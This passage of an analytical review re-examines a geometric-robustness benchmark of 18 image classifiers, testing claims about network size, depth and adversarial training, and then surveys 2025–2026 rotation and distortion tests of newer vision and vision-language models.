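| Mixer | 72.2 | 27.2 | 23.4 | 60 |
| ViT, 32 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 88 |
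| ResNet34 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 22 |

Every network loses at least 20 points between the original photographs and the worst transformations found. ResNet34 and the ViT with 32-pixel patches lose more than 50.

### A ceiling and an estimate

Attack accuracy is an upper limit on the share of these photographs for which a network is robust, because for every photograph counted as a failure, the search found a transformation that makes the network misclassify it. A longer search could lower the figure but not raise it.

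A few of the failures might lie just outside the stated range if the experiments used the matrix printed in the paper, which can rotate a picture by up to 22 degrees.

The next column relies on sampled slopes, so it is only an estimate and can be too high or too low. For Swin, the table therefore establishes that the robust share is at most 34.6 percent, but not that it is at least 13.2 percent.

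The two columns differ by less than 10 points for 14 of the 18 networks. The gap is 21.4 points for Swin, 19.8 for XCiT, 16.6 for PiT and 22.9 for ResNet50. For Swin, this gap is about 107 photographs on which GeoRobust found no failure but its estimate did not rule one out. Swin's margin could be changing more abruptly than other networks' margins. The formula uses the steepest slope found anywhere in the parameter box, so one abrupt change, even far from the lowest margin, is enough to make the estimate negative. Without results for individual photographs, it is impossible to tell how many of the 107 are fragile.

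ResNet50's gap probably has a different cause, since its figures seem to come from a run with different settings. GeoRobust averaged only 805 queries per photograph on this network, compared with 1,278 to 1,661 on the other 17. In the earlier comparison with grid search, it made 1,295 queries on a ResNet50 under the same transformations, despite a lower limit (2,000 queries instead of 3,000), and 46 percent of the photographs had a positive estimate, not 31.12 percent. A share of 31.12 percent is also impossible with 500 photographs, because it would equal 155.6 photographs. Fewer queries usually leave a larger box around the lowest margin, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

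### Are larger networks more robust?

Wang and colleagues report a positive correlation between robustness and the number of parameters. We can check this by ranking the 18 networks by size and by estimated share, then comparing the two orders. The rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.09 for estimated share and 0.23 for attack accuracy. With 18 networks, two unrelated lists would rarely give a value above roughly 0.47.

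The ordinary correlation coefficient, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is higher, at 0.36 for the estimated share. Almost all of this correlation comes from the large ViT and the large BEiT, which are far bigger than the other models and do fairly well. Without them, the coefficient is −0.08.

Individual comparisons also show that larger networks are not always more robust. The smallest network, gMLP, scores 40.8 percent under attack, close to the 41.2 percent of a ViT with more than four times as many parameters. ResNet101 beats the large ViT by 5 points with less than a sixth as many parameters.

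The printed parameter counts for the two BEiT networks are also doubtful. The smaller BEiT has the same number of layers and the same width as the ViT with 16-pixel patches, so it should have about 86 million parameters instead of 65 million. The larger BEiT should have about 300 million. Both printed counts match the totals without the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, so the program that counted the parameters may have skipped them. Correcting the counts raises their rank correlation with the estimated share only to 0.16.

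Size seems to help more within a family of networks. Under attack, the large ViT is 8 points better than the smaller one with the same patch size, and the large BEiT is 9.2 points better than the smaller BEiT. The larger networks also classify more of the original photographs correctly, but that explains only part of the gain. The smaller ViT keeps 51 percent of its correct answers under attack, compared with 59 percent for the large one. For BEiT, the figures are 67 and 77 percent. Inception v4 does 12 points better than v3.

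The table thus supports the narrower claim that the larger member of a family is often more robust, though even this does not hold for ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152. Patch size can matter more than the number of parameters. The two smaller ViTs have nearly the same number of parameters, but the one with 16-pixel patches scores 17.8 points higher under attack than the one with 32-pixel patches.

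Accuracy on the original photographs predicts attack accuracy much better than size does, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a network cannot be robust on a photograph that it already misclassifies. But accuracy on the originals differs by only 21 points across the table, while attack accuracy differs by 55. Whatever makes a network accurate also seems to help with rotations and shifts. There are exceptions, such as Swin, which is more accurate than ResNet101 on the originals but almost 20 points less accurate under attack.

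### Does depth help more than width?

Wang and colleagues also conclude that adding layers improves geometric robustness more than widening them does. The ResNets are the natural models for testing this, since the number in each name is the number of layers.

Attack accuracy is 54.0 percent with 50 layers, 54.2 percent with 101 and 53.8 percent with 152. If there were 500 photographs, these percentages correspond to 270, 271 and 269 photographs. Tripling the depth made no measurable difference to attack accuracy. The estimated share rises from 31.12 percent to 48.2 and 46.2 percent, but the 31.12 percent figure is the suspect one. If the 46 percent from the earlier run is more accurate, the improvement almost disappears.

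WideResNet50 is as deep as ResNet50 but has wider layers. It does 4.6 points worse under attack, so the extra width didn't help here either. It is less clear whether the width hurt, because the two networks may have been trained differently.

The strongest apparent evidence that depth improves robustness is the rise in accuracy under attack from 10.6 percent for ResNet34 to 54.0 percent for ResNet50. The 16 extra layers probably did not cause this rise, since the 51 layers added in ResNet101 brought no further gain. ResNet50 also uses a different type of building block. The two models' weights probably come from different training recipes, because ResNet34 is 14 points less accurate on the original photographs, whereas the two architectures usually differ by only a few points after the same training. The transformers don't show whether depth helps either, since the large ViT and the large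 BEiT are both deeper and wider than their smaller versions.

### The effect of adversarial training

The table includes one adversarially trained network, an Inception v3. Its attack accuracy is 30.6 percent, against 28.2 for the ordinary version, and its share with a positive estimate is 27.0 percent, against 24.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not significantly improve geometric robustness.

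This reading fits the numbers. The difference under attack is about 12 photographs, which chance could easily produce. The adversarially trained network also classified about 7 more of the original photographs correctly, so part of the difference is unrelated to transformations.

However, a single pair of networks is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Training against strong pixel noise normally lowers accuracy on original images, by 12 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. This Inception v3 lost no accuracy, which suggests that its training used weak attacks. The stronger evidence for the same conclusion still comes from the earlier work on small images, where noise training left networks almost defenceless against rotations and shifts.

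### What else differs between the networks

The benchmark compares finished networks that different groups trained in different ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Engstrom and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy under a grid search by 21.4 points through worst-of-10 training, without changing the architecture. That gain is slightly larger than the difference in attack accuracy between the large ViT and the ordinary Inception v3. Many modern training recipes randomly rotate, shear or shift some training images, and Wang and colleagues don't list which of the 18 networks were trained this way.

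Training data also differs, because developers often train transformers on a much larger collection before fine-tuning them on ImageNet, but usually trained the older convolutional networks on ImageNet alone. BEiT also learned to fill in hidden patches from the visible ones before it learned any labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that "bidirectional modelling" may explain its robustness, but attention in an ordinary ViT is bidirectional too, because every patch can draw on every other one. BEiT's 15-point advantage over the ViT with the same patches could come from the task of filling in patches, the data, or the different way BEiT represents patch positions.

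Input size affects how severe the test is. A shift of 22.4 pixels is 10 percent of the width of a 224-pixel picture, but only 7.5 percent of the width of the 299-pixel pictures that the Inception networks normally take. If the test gave these networks smaller pictures, they ran at a size they weren't trained on. The paper doesn't state the input size, so the Inception networks' low scores are hard to interpret.

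### Tests of more recent models

The benchmark appeared in 2023, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover newer networks. All of these results come from testing models on chosen transformations, not from certifying them or searching a continuous range for the worst case.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, tested a ResNet50 and a ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on all ImageNet classes. They rotated each picture by 15, 30 and 45 degrees in both directions. In the other tests, they warped the picture by moving its corners, shrank it to between 50 and 80 percent of its size, or took ten crops from an enlarged version to imitate shifts. The figures are average accuracies, in percent.

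| Network | Original | Rotated | Warped | Shrunk | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.34 | 67.65 | 77.82 | 75.82 | 72.58 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75 | 75.38 | 80.04 | 78.89 | 78.07 |

Rotation lowers the ResNet50's average accuracy by 12.7 points and the ConvNeXt-B's by 8.4. These losses are small next to the GeoRobust results, but an average over angles can hide many failures. If a network misclassified a different tenth of the photographs at each of six angles, its average accuracy would be 90 percent, but it would classify only 40 percent of the photographs correctly at all six.

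Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. This raised ResNet50's accuracy on rotated pictures by 0.69 points and lowered ConvNeXt-B's by 0.16. They also claim consistent gains for a vision transformer, but the table they cite has no results for rotation, warping or scaling.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, on 49 kinds of image change. The models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, flipping the picture vertically lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average across nine of the models. Flipping it horizontally lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, and the strongest elastic distortion, which bends the picture unevenly, lowered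 it by 23 to 27 points, depending on the model family.

Even at the strongest setting, ordinary rotation and shear each lowered average accuracy on MMBench by less than the vertical flip did. The losses from flips should be interpreted with some caution, because Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and expected answers unchanged. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

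Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness is "not a function of parameter count", but their figures resemble the pattern in the 18-classifier table. Within each of three families, larger models lost slightly less accuracy on MMBench, between 0.4 and 1.4 points less for a tenfold increase in size. This is weak evidence about geometric transformations, because each family has only two or three models and the losses are averaged over changes that include noise, blur and colour. On a second set of questions, the larger Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones.

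In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested four vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They compared each encoder's numbers for upright and rotated characters. The numbers stayed similar up to about 30 degrees of rotation and then diverged, fastest in DINOv2. Those first 30 degrees cover most of the range that verification papers use, but similar numbers don't guarantee the same label. When a classifier's top two scores are close, a small change in the numbers can be enough to change the label.

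Qiu and colleagues then asked whole models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5 percent of photograph pairs but only 75.6 percent of pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 92.7 and 76.9 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" almost every time and recognised only 0.5 percent of the rotated photographs. The photographs were rotated by quarter and half turns and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the type of picture may not explain the whole gap.

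Recognising that a picture is rotated is a different ability from labelling it correctly. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the orientation of a photograph. GPT-4o was right for 99 percent of upright pictures and 93 percent of upside-down ones, but for only 69 percent of those turned 90 degrees anticlockwise and 19 percent of those turned 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro couldn't reliably distinguish the two sideways orientations either, although people were right more than 97 percent of the time. A network whose internal features were identical at every angle would be perfectly robust to rotation but unable to tell orientations apart, so low scores on this test don't show whether rotation changes a model's labels.

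*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested vision-language models on half turns. Many could read both the original picture and its upside-down version, but could not predict from the original alone what the upside-down version would look like.
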